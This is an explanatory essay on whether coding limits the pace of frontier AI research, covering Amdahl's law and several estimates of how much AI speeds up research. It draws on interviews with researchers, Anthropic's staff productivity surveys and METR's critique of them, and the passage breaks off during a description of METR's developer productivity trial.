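# Whether coding is the bottleneck in frontier AI research

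## What it means for coding to be the bottleneck

Frontier AI research is the work of making each new large AI model better than the last. A handful of companies do most of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their researchers spend much of the day on software that trains models, tests them and keeps thousands of chips busy. Since 2025, AI systems have taken over a growing part of that work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

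Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. How much faster its models improve as a result depends on what limits the research. The limit could be writing code, or it could be experiment compute, the computing power a company spends on testing ideas rather than on the final training of a model it releases. Experiments also take time to finish, however many chips are available, and someone has to come up with ideas worth testing. The bottleneck is the input that would speed progress most if there were more of it, given present amounts of the others.

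### From an idea to an adopted improvement

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, broke the job of a frontier AI company's research staff into more than sixty tasks. It modelled the list on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks. O\*NET's entry for computer research scientists is too vague to help, since its first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch's staff also rated each of their tasks from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement), and they admit that the ratings are subjective. Epoch's tasks fall into six phases, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

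A hypothetical but ordinary project shows what happens in each. A team wants to try sparse attention. A language model uses attention to relate each piece of a text to the others. Sparse attention compares only some of the pairs, so it needs less computation.

Somebody first has to choose sparse attention over a dozen other ideas and give it a share of the chips. That takes research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results, and almost no code. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and six stressed how much depends on these early choices, though by their descriptions the choosing itself takes little time.

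In the design phase, the team turns the idea into an experiment by deciding which model to modify, what to compare it with, and what result would count as success. Scale is difficult to choose. A small model takes little compute to train, but some new algorithms work at large scale and fail at small scale, according to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers. A small-scale test can therefore lead the team to drop a good idea, while a large-scale test uses compute that other teams want.

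Most of the code is written in the build phase. Someone has to swap out the attention mechanism in a large existing codebase, keep the code fast on the hardware, and write the evaluation. The first version rarely works. One of Owen's interviewees expected about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method.

The team then launches the training runs and waits. How long a run takes depends on the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of chips, and writing code faster doesn't shorten it. Experiment turnaround is the time from launching an experiment to having a usable result, including time lost to failures. Coding skill affects turnaround indirectly, because someone has to debug those failures. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag in about two hours, where the company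 would normally have expected two to three days of work. Faster debugging can therefore remove some of the waiting in AI research, but not the time the chips spend on computation.

Suppose the sparse model comes out slightly worse than the ordinary one. The idea may be bad, the code may have a bug, or the training settings may have suited the ordinary model better. Analysing the result takes a little code for plots and a lot of judgement, and it often sends the team back to an earlier phase. Owen describes the workflow as recursive, because a bug or a surprising result starts a smaller round of hypotheses and experiments inside the first one. A project can go through building and running many times before it produces a useful result.

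If the result holds up, the team still has to communicate it, which in practice means convincing the people in charge of the next big training run. The company's model improves only when the change goes into that run. OpenAI points out that all of these steps have to go right together, and that a failure at one can stall the whole loop.

### What people mean by the phrase

"Coding is the bottleneck" can stand for at least three claims:

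- Coding takes most of researchers' time.
- Faster coding would speed up progress.
- With coding out of the way, nothing else would hold progress back.

You can't tell from timesheets alone whether faster coding would help, because coding can fill most of the day without determining how fast the research moves. If the sparse-attention researcher writes the code for the next experiment while the current one trains, halving the coding time frees an afternoon, but the result still arrives on the same day. Conversely, a ten-line fix that restarts a stalled two-week run takes little time but matters a great deal.

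There is reasonable evidence on how much time researchers spend coding. All eight of Owen's interviewees described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. In an analysis of Anthropic's code figures for the AI evaluation group METR, Kwa (2026) estimates that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. That is roughly the median of what the people Kwa asked found reasonable, and Kwa is quite unsure of it.

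The companies with the most dramatic coding figures don't make the much stronger claim that nothing else would hold progress back. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, with compute as a further limit. Anthropic expects human review to be the next constraint if people can't read code as fast as Claude produces it.

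### Amdahl's law

There is a standard rule for how far speeding up one part of a job can speed up the whole. Computer engineers call it Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in the 1960s that adding processors to a computer helps only with the work that they can share. The part of the job that stays slow limits the overall gain. If a share *p* of the time goes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

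Suppose the sparse-attention project takes 100 hours of work, 40 of them coding. If AI makes coding ten times faster, those 40 hours become 4 and the other 60 don't change, so the project takes 64 hours and goes 1.56 times faster. If coding took no time, the project would still take 60 hours and would go 1.67 times faster. Making coding ten times faster therefore gets nearly all of the possible gain, saving 36 of the 40 hours.

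The speedup depends heavily on coding's share of the work. If coding were 80% of the work, the same tenfold improvement would make the project 3.6 times faster, and no improvement in coding could make it more than five times faster. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the example of a research project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Making those steps a hundred times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%. The speedup also depends on whether we count only working time or all calendar time. If the sparse-attention project included another 100 hours in which the team could only wait for training runs, tenfold faster coding would cut the total from 200 hours to 164, making the project 1.22 times faster.

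*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) compares three generations of coding tools, from autocomplete to agents. It argues that in ordinary software companies, the large gains on single tasks shrink at each step toward a finished product.

But Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same amount of code, and of everything else, as before. Researchers who save 36 hours will use that time. They may test a second variant, add a comparison they would have skipped, or write a tool that spots a doomed training run in its first hour, which uses code to save compute. Economists call two inputs substitutes when one can replace the other in this way, and complements when more of one helps little without the other, so Amdahl's law treats coding and the other inputs as perfect complements.

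Anthropic's own figures count against that extreme. If each project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work, the volume of code can grow no faster than the number of finished projects. The formula caps that growth at 1.67 times in the example above, or at two times if coding was half the work. As Kwa points out, the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic reports would then be impossible. Researchers must be putting more code into each project or taking on different projects. In Kwa's simplest model, they keep spending the same share of their hours on code, and each doubling of the code raises their output by a fixed percentage. Under that model, a researcher who spends 40% of the time coding and now codes ten times faster gets about 2.5 times as much done, compared with 1.56 times under Amdahl's law.

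The extra code may not be worth that much, because people also choose different projects when code is easier to produce. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Presumably nobody would have spent four years on it, though, and Anthropic itself offers the case as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise. Counting it as four years saved would overstate what the company gained. Kwa gives smaller examples from METR, such as diagramming the dependencies between all of a project's tasks, or redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Code like this is worth something, but less than the code people would have written by hand.

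### Coding uplift, researcher uplift and the pace of progress

Much confusion comes from quoting one kind of speed-up as if it were another. Coding uplift is how many times faster people write and debug code with AI. Researcher uplift is how many times faster *all* of a researcher's work would have to go, including meetings and thinking, to match the value that AI adds. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, explains this as a choice in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model). A company could keep its AI, or give it up and have staff who do everything some number of times faster. The uplift is the number that would make the two options equally valuable to the company. Redwood thinks having that many times more staff would be worth much less. The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve, and it depends on both labour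 and compute.

Kwa's estimate for Anthropic shows how much larger the speed-up in coding can be than the speed-up in overall AI progress. Suppose that researchers spent half their time on code before AI and still do. An eightfold rise in code output then means a coding uplift of eight. In Kwa's simplest model, that gives a researcher uplift of 2.83, since AI has sped up only half of the work. Research also needs experiment compute, which coding agents do not supply. Using Redwood's rough weights for labour and compute, Kwa gets a research speed-up of 1.77. Models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. Redwood attributes about a third of AI progress to that and two thirds to better algorithms. Applying the same split to Kwa's 1.77 makes overall progress about 1.5 times faster.

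So the figure falls from eight to one and a half, without anyone having made a mistake. Every figure in the calculation is rough. The eight is based on lines of code, so if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, the figures derived from it are too high. But Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code, which probably makes the result too low.

The share of code that AI writes, such as Anthropic's 80%, is a separate measure. Redwood finds it hard to convert into any of these quantities, partly because people still spend time learning enough about a task to tell the AI what to do.

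### Why software-engineering tests come into it

The question matters beyond the companies because people who worry about recursive self-improvement have often looked to coding tests for early signs of it. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. If coding is the bottleneck, a model that passes these tests is close to being able to speed up its own development. If the bottleneck is compute or research taste, a model can pass them all and change the pace of progress only slightly. OpenAI released the best-known of these tests, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. At the time, the company was using SWE-bench as one of several measures of model autonomy, a risk category in its safety framework.

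SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 public Python software projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the model gets the code from before the original repair, along with the text of the bug report or request, and has to edit the code to resolve it. It never sees the tests that decide the outcome, which include tests that failed before the original repair and must now pass, and tests that already passed and must still pass, to show that the edit broke nothing else. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 problems from an older version of the benchmark, and threw out those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. The developers judged that only 45 of the 500 remaining problems would take an engineer more than an hour.

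Nearly all of this work falls under building in Epoch's phases. Someone else has already chosen and described the problem, hidden tests check whether the answer is right, and no one has to wait a week for a training run or interpret an ambiguous result. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of what the company wanted to know about autonomy.

Since then the scores have become a poor measure even of coding ability. The best model solved a third of the problems in OpenAI's tests in August 2024, and by February 2026 the record was 80.9%. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could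 also recite the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, evidently because it had seen them in training. OpenAI no longer reports its scores on the benchmark.

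## What AI researchers say in interviews

In 2024, Owen asked eight researchers and engineers whether an AI that passed tests of engineering skill would also speed up AI research. Four had worked on large language models at frontier companies or on leading open-source models. The others worked on new algorithms, improving models after their main training, or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

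### Engineering goes first

Owen described two tasks that were then too hard for any AI system, and asked each person what would change if an AI agent could do them unaided. In one, a small version of the sparse-attention project, the agent gets a codebase and a trained model, swaps in sparse attention, trains the model a little further and measures the model's performance. In the other, the agent has to find and fix a timing error in code that runs on graphics chips.

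Five of the eight participants thought an agent that could carry out well-defined experiments would significantly speed up AI research, and six thought the same of an agent that could debug. One participant had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention and expected such an agent to free up 60% of their working time. Another estimated the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project".

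The researchers' forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. All eight expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Only two expected agents that would write the code and run the experiments from a plain-language description. Four expected better assistants that would fully automate few tasks. The other two expected a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% extremely optimistic. Less than two years later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. The group had correctly predicted which part of the job would be automated first, but most of them underestimated how soon it would happen.

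Some of the participants' doubts have held up better, because they were about how much automated coding would help, not when it would arrive. One participant argued that researchers doing new work have to write the code themselves, because they see each decision as they make it and need to remember those decisions when a result looks wrong. If that's right, some of the time an agent saves on coding is later spent working out what the agent did. Another participant thought that an assistant working beside a person could never add much, and that research would suddenly accelerate only if AI replaced the person.

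Even the sceptics thought engineering mattered. The participant who expected to save only hours or days said an agent would be far more useful if it could find bugs that produce wrong results without an error message. Owen wrote in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) that essentially everyone thought automated engineering would speed up research substantially, but they disagreed about how good it would have to be.

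Participants in three of the interviews brought up compute, mostly the amount needed to run the agents. They thought that if agents needed a lot of it, companies might prefer to use their spare chips for experiments and larger models.

### What 900 times the labour would buy

In March 2024, Forethought's interviewer asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company. Each copy would have the original's skills and think 30 times as fast, so the company would have 900 times as much research labour. The copies would run on separate compute, while the compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate.

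Each researcher picked a project of at least a month that they had worked on and estimated how long it would have taken in this world. They then estimated how soon the company would make the overall AI progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 or 30 years. The interviewer also went through a list of ways to get more out of the same compute, such as experiments that never have bugs. In the table, the speed-ups for overall progress are the normal time divided by the shortened time. The last two columns apply only to the experimental part of a project.

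| Researcher | One past project | AI progress overall | Bug-free experiments | Better-designed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× for 3 years' progress, 3× for 30 | 1.3× | 1.15× |
| 2 | 2× to 10× | 3.3× for 5 years' progress | 1.5× to 2× | Less than bug-free experiments |
| 3 | 8× to 11×, possibly much more | 20× for 60 years' progress | 2× to 5× | 2× to 4× |
| 4 | 10× | 10× for 3 years' progress, about 3× for 10 | 2× to 5× | 2× to 5× |
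| 5 | No estimate | 3× for 3 years' progress, 5× to 10× for 10 | 1.05× | 1.1× to 1.15× |

Forethought summarises the overall estimates as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. Even the top of that range is far below 900. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of research labour, a speed-up of 2 implies a power of about 0.1, and a speed-up of 20 implies a power of about 0.44. Each doubling of labour would then make progress about 7% to 36% faster.

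The copies in this scenario do everything researchers do, including coming up with ideas. A company that automated only its coding should gain less, so each researcher's figure is roughly an upper limit on what they would expect from automating coding alone. The lowest figure, 1.5, is no higher than Kwa's rough estimate of how much AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic by 2026, and it's hard to see how both could be right.

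Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint on what so much labour could achieve. One said a company could still find improvements in many places, such as the model's architecture and the mix of training data, but that testing any of them takes compute. Another thought compute was already the limit in March 2024, because a backlog of experiments was waiting to run.

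One way around this is to run smaller experiments. According to the interviews, these use little compute and mostly take someone's time to write the code, so much faster coding would let a company test many more ideas. Even perfect code would help large experiments less, because teams usually find the bugs at small scale before they start the big run.

Small experiments can give misleading results. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4, but may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2.

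The researchers disagreed most about how much better anyone could choose and design experiments. One thought that a few experiments are worth far more than all the others, and that abundant labour might find more of the valuable ones. Another replied, in effect, that good researchers already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. They disagreed just as much about the importance of how a company allocates its people and chips. Researcher 3 thought better priorities could make a whole project 10 to 100 times faster, while Researcher 4 said priorities don't matter very much.

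Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. Researcher 5 expected gains of only 5 to 20% from each of the listed ways to use compute better, which multiply to a combined gain of about 1.5 times. Yet the same person expected ten years of progress in one or two years. The rest would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from new ideas or work that needs little compute. The group named some work of that kind. One researcher thought that a shortage of talent held back fine-tuning (short extra training that adapts a model to a purpose) more than a shortage of compute did. Another would have set most of the copies to writing training data for the next model.

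### What ten times the compute would buy

In the same month, Dwarkesh Patel asked the matching question about compute in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, a podcast episode that Metacast's listing dates to 28 March 2024. He asked Sholto Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, how much more effective he would be as a researcher with ten times as many chips for experiments. Douglas answered for the whole Gemini programme, which he guessed would go "maybe five times faster".

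Patel called this an "elasticity of 0.5". The elasticity here is the percentage by which progress speeds up for each extra 1% of compute. (Economic models of research often use a different number, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.) If it is constant, ten times the compute multiplies the pace by 10 raised to that power, so Douglas's guess implies

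elasticity = log 5 / log 10 ≈ 0.7

Patel presumably divided five by ten to get an elasticity of 0.5, but at that elasticity, ten times the compute would make the programme only about 3.2 times faster. At 0.7, each doubling of compute makes progress about 62% faster, well above the 7 to 36% that Forethought's researchers implied for a doubling of labour.

By that comparison, compute was the bottleneck in early 2024, but the comparison is loose. Douglas was answering off the cuff and added "or something like that". Returns to labour probably also shrink as labour grows 900-fold, so the first doubling could be worth much more than 36%.

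Douglas gave a better argument for the same view. Google had about 180,000 employees, many of them excellent software engineers, and Douglas argued that it could have put more of them on Gemini if engineering were holding the programme back. Douglas concluded that Gemini was short of compute and research taste. On this account, researchers spend most of their day working out why things failed. They have long lists of ideas, and the hard part is deciding which to pursue.

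But a company may fail to use more engineers because people are hard to coordinate, even when their work would be valuable. Douglas called this a complex organisational problem, and later said that AI systems are easier to bring up to speed than people. One of Forethought's interviewees worried that AI copies might slow each other down by reviewing each other's code, as members of a large staff do. The argument therefore depends partly on how well AI agents can share work, which nobody could observe at scale in 2024.

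Trenton Bricken, the other guest, disagreed with Douglas about Bricken's own work on Anthropic's interpretability team, where he said a shortage of talented engineers was a big bottleneck. He said the team had far more ideas than it could test, and progress depended on how quickly someone could build an experiment, read the result and try the next thing. This fits what Forethought heard about small experiments. Examining an existing model presumably takes much less compute than training new ones, so the engineer's time matters more relative to compute. Douglas also thought the best researchers stand out by how fast they can try things at small scale. So coding may well be the bottleneck in some kinds of AI research and compute in others, even within one company.

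### Company staff and academics

The largest of the interview studies took place a year and a half later, in August and September 2025, when coding agents were available but did not yet write most of the companies' code. Field, Raymond Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students. The other five came from large technology companies, a start-up and nonprofits.

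Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described much the same path, in which AI first makes researchers faster, mainly at coding, then takes over parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs the whole research cycle. One company researcher saw hardly any gap between the stages, because a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML [machine learning] R&D".

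Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first part to be harder to automate. Many of them said AI lacked creativity or taste. Two thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas but had trouble telling good ones from bad. A doctoral student said this might be hard to learn because models tend to learn what is typical in their data, while most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Human experts with decades of experience also struggle to pick out the exceptional ideas.

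Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected that automation would first require a conceptual breakthrough. But one of the most confident accounts came from a professor, who described AI research as essentially a huge search through the settings that affect a model and saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

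In a follow-up a year later, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) reported that 12 of the 21 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected current trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers. Yet 16 of all 25 interviewees at some point doubted the feedback loop, in which each improvement speeds up the next. At least three people must therefore have expressed both views. Whether AI can do the work is a separate question from how much faster progress would then be, and many people who make confident claims about automated research answer only the first question, which is easier.

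Participants gave several explanations for the split between companies and universities. They said that people who believe in rapid progress go to work at the companies, where they see new models before anyone else does, and one described watching one sceptical argument after another turn out to be false. The companies also need to impress investors. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one participant said that raising the subject could get a researcher taken for a crackpot.

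All of these could be true, and the interviews aren't enough to tell which are. The record since 2024 favours the optimists on coding, which somewhat supports the view that closeness to the work helps. It supports their views on the feedback loop less strongly, because nobody had yet seen the loop in operation.

Field and colleagues also asked what might limit automated research. Compute came up in 11 interviews and data in five. Some interviewees saw compute as an engineering problem that companies would solve by building more, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. In 10 interviews, compute also came up as a reason to keep the best models inside the company, because chips that are serving customers can't be used for research. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' pay. If so, a company with a very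 good AI researcher would face a new shortage of compute, because running the AI would take chips that its experiments also need. Forethought's scenario omits this competition because it assumes that the copies of the AI have their own chips.

These counts show how many people brought up each subject in a loosely structured conversation, so someone who never mentioned compute may still have thought it important. Field alone decided how to group the remarks into themes, and the team used Claude to sort participants into categories for the charts.

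When the interviewer asked what milestones would change people's minds, the most common answer was coding (eight mentions). A professor wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Several would watch the length of tasks AI can complete, which METR measures by how long a skilled person would need. One company researcher was waiting for AI to complete 40-hour tasks, about five doublings beyond what it could handle at the time.

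Fewer people proposed milestones for judgement, and theirs were more demanding. A doctoral student wanted an AI to propose a new approach to the later stages of training and show that it works on a model with 30 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). A researcher at a large technology company would look for progress on tests of whether models can judge ideas, particularly in areas they weren't trained on. Someone at a nonprofit preferred to measure directly how much AI adds to researchers' output inside the companies.

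By August 2026, Field could already cite a few systems that cover more of the research cycle. AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana, ran its own experiments and wrote papers that passed peer review at workshops. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a program that changes a model's training code, trains the model, keeps the change if it helps and starts again. The program uses an automatic test to choose which changes to keep, which removes much of the judgement that participants thought would be hardest to automate.

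### Four pictures of the same evidence

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people who disagree about these questions for a day and a half. They came from AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits, and included Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of an essay arguing that AI is a "normal technology" that will change the world gradually. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of automation in mind, and it describes four such pictures.

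In the scenario they call *explosion*, AI does a growing share of the research, and each improvement makes the next come sooner. AI might at first make research 20% more productive, then ten times as productive, then a thousand times. Tasks that are hard to automate slow progress only briefly, because faster research soon produces an AI that can do them.

In the *fizzle* scenario, AI also comes to do most of the research. But further improvements get harder to find, and the extra research doesn't make up for that, so capabilities level off fairly early.

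In the scenario named after *Amdahl's law*, automation stops partway. For example, AI might write the code and run the experiments while people still have to come up with new research programmes, so those people set the pace.

Finally, in the *expanding pie*, researchers keep finding that progress needs new kinds of contributions that AI can't yet make. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

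Coding could be fully automated in any of the four. Anthropic's figure of 80% is equally what you would expect on the way to an explosion or shortly before something else replaces coding as the constraint. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the matter in advance, because each side can already explain evidence that seems to go against it.

In one example from 2025, models were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as evidence that models lacked general intelligence. People who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the screen, and predict rapid improvement once engineers fixed it. Expectations also affect how people interpret AI taking over a new task. Optimists expect the gain to help automate the next task, while sceptics suspect that AI has taken over the tasks that are easiest to specify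 and check, so success on them is weak evidence about the rest.

The workshop may have been a little too pessimistic about finding evidence to tell an explosion from a fizzle. The two look alike early on, but they should be distinguishable once most of the research is automated, because progress speeds up in an explosion and slows down in a fizzle. That is late for a warning, but Toner and colleagues suggest some earlier signs. If researchers at a heavily automated company keep taking on new kinds of work that AI can't do, that is evidence for the "expanding pie" view. If the company starts giving much of its compute to experiments that AI designed, its managers have evidently come to trust the AI's research taste.

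Participants also described how they were using AI at the time. A machine-learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken hours. A company employee had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises on during training. One person could not have built nearly that many without AI, so faster coding led directly to more training material. The anecdote doesn't show how much the environments improved the next model.

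### Where the answers clash, and how far to trust them

In both the 2024 and 2025 interviews, most researchers expected coding to be automated first and research judgement to be harder to automate. The two groups seem to disagree about compute. Most of the five researchers Forethought interviewed saw it as the main obstacle, while the eight Owen interviewed talked much more about the time engineering takes.

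The answers differ largely because the interviewees were asked different questions. Owen asked people about their present work, and engineering filled most of their days. Forethought asked what would still limit research if labour were almost free, which makes compute a likely answer. Both groups could be right if coding was an important limit in 2024 and compute becomes the main one once AI does the coding. Sholto Douglas and the researcher with the backlog made the stronger claim that compute was already the tighter limit, but Bricken's reply shows that this was not true for everyone.

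We should be less confident in the numbers for a few reasons. Forethought found all five interviewees through its authors' professional contacts, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. In a scripted question, Forethought asked which bottlenecks had stopped an imagined project from going even faster, which assumes there were some. The five answers are also not quite independent, because at least one interviewee heard what others had answered. This person had a reason to hope that compute would be a bottleneck, and was glad to learn that people expected it to be, because the idea of an intelligence explosion through software alone "just sounds terrifying".

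Field and colleagues interviewed a wider group, but only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. They found many of the 25 through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, or through other participants, though they also looked for people who disagreed.

Anonymous researchers can contradict their employers, and some of them probably say more than they would in public. But Forethought's interviewer promised not to ask for specific details of anyone's current work, so an outsider can't check a claim like the one about the backlog. That would require knowing how long the queue was and how many of the waiting experiments would have taught the company anything.

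A bigger problem with the 2024 interviews is their age. Those researchers had used AI that completed lines of code or wrote small modules, so they had to imagine working with agents that build whole experiments. Most of Owen's group doubted they would see such agents within five years. People who have since worked with such agents every day can answer from experience, as they did in METR's later interviews at Anthropic and in the companies' staff surveys. Toner and colleagues rate researchers' impressions among the most valuable and easily collected signs of automation, but warn that they are sometimes misleading.

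Interviews are useful for learning how a limit works. A survey could have found that people expect compute to matter, but it probably would not have revealed that coding time dominates small experiments and compute dominates large ones. If the researchers are right, automated coding should first increase the number of small experiments, and should affect the models themselves only to the extent that small results hold at large scale.

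The interviews help least on experiment turnaround. Forethought's researchers complained about how long experiments take, but the discussion then treated this as a shortage of compute. More chips help much less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence on compute as mixed, and finds no direct evidence on how much processes that simply take time could slow progress.

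## Surveys of research staff and the trials that test them

With a survey, researchers can ask a hundred people, rather than a few interviewees, questions such as how much more they get done with AI. Anthropic has published several surveys of its own staff. METR has criticised these surveys and run trials that test whether people can answer such questions correctly.

### Anthropic's figures, from 1.2 to 4

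In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said that AI let them get 50% more done, and that the gain had been 20% a year earlier. They used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28%.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" and offered eight answers. One covered all losses, one meant no significant change, and six covered gains of different sizes. The top answer, chosen by 14% of respondents, was more than 100% more done in the same time, so it did not distinguish people who had become five times as productive from those who had slightly more than doubled their productivity. The survey also asked for each person's name and relied on memory for the previous year's figure.

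The next two surveys were much smaller. METR (2026) notes that those in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. (A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that a company publishes with the model.) The 16 people who answered for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, estimated gains of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, according to the passage quoted in the newsletter *The Memo* (2026). With so few respondents, removing a single answer of 700% would lower the mean to about 115%.

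The best-known figure comes from a March 2026 poll about Mythos Preview, which METR says was conducted on Slack. It reached 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic's April system card reports a geometric mean "on the order of 4×" compared with having no AI. A few huge answers affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary mean. The median answer was also about 4.

| Period the answers describe | Respondents | Output compared with no AI |
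|---|---|---|
| August 2024, from memory a year later | 132 | 1.2× on average |
| August 2025 | 132 | 1.5× on average |
| February 2026, with Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.5× on average, median 2× |
| March 2026, with Mythos Preview | 130 | About 4×, both geometric mean and median |

The surveys did not all measure the same thing, which makes the growth rates some forecasters fit to these numbers less reliable. The August 2025 form could not record a fourfold gain. The groups also differed, since the first survey covered product teams as well as research teams. Staff probably gained more from AI in 2026 than in 2025, because the models had improved so much, but how steeply the gains rose is much less certain.

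The meaning of the fourfold figure was also unclear at first. Redwood Research complained that the system card didn't explain what "productivity uplift" meant or how far Anthropic itself believed the number. Anthropic later explained in *When AI builds itself* that staff had estimated how much output they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. It added that the true gain in March was probably somewhat lower, but that it found the overall claim plausible.

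Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes the pace of research rather than the output of individuals. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

### METR's objections

Anthropic also asked the 16 people who assessed Opus 4.6 whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The company's models had already passed most of its automated tests, so its February 2026 Risk Report relied mainly on this survey to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research.

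METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found the survey too weak for that purpose. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people chose it, Anthropic couldn't tell whether they thought the chance was close to zero or close to 50%. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

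The wording also encouraged low answers. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and Anthropic told staff in the first line that their answers would be a main input to that decision. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five people nevertheless gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have contacted someone who misread the question and answered too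 low.

METR also considered 16 responses a small sample, and its own trials made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work. It still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, mostly for reasons outside the survey. These included its own tests of the model and months of public use without a credible report of such automation.

Most of these flaws would make AI look less capable than it is, but the usual worry about productivity questions is that people overestimate their gains. Answers in a single survey can therefore be too low on one question and too high on another, and a larger sample would fix neither problem.

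METR also objected to the argument itself, because whether AI can do a researcher's whole job doesn't settle how much it could speed up research. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, no model would have completely replaced a researcher, but METR thinks progress could still become massively faster.

Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question about Mythos Preview in April. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would drop if it discussed the question with respondents, but it did not do so this time. The weaknesses staff reported included managing a vague task for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities, research taste, and checking work,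 none of which faster coding would necessarily fix.

### Developers who felt faster and were slower

METR's doubts about self-reports come from an experiment in the first half of 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who maintained established open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years. One project was jsdom, which reproduces most of a web browser in JavaScript.

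The developers completed 246 tasks in their own projects. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task, so a difference in average completion time couldn't come from developers saving the easy tasks for AI. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude models.

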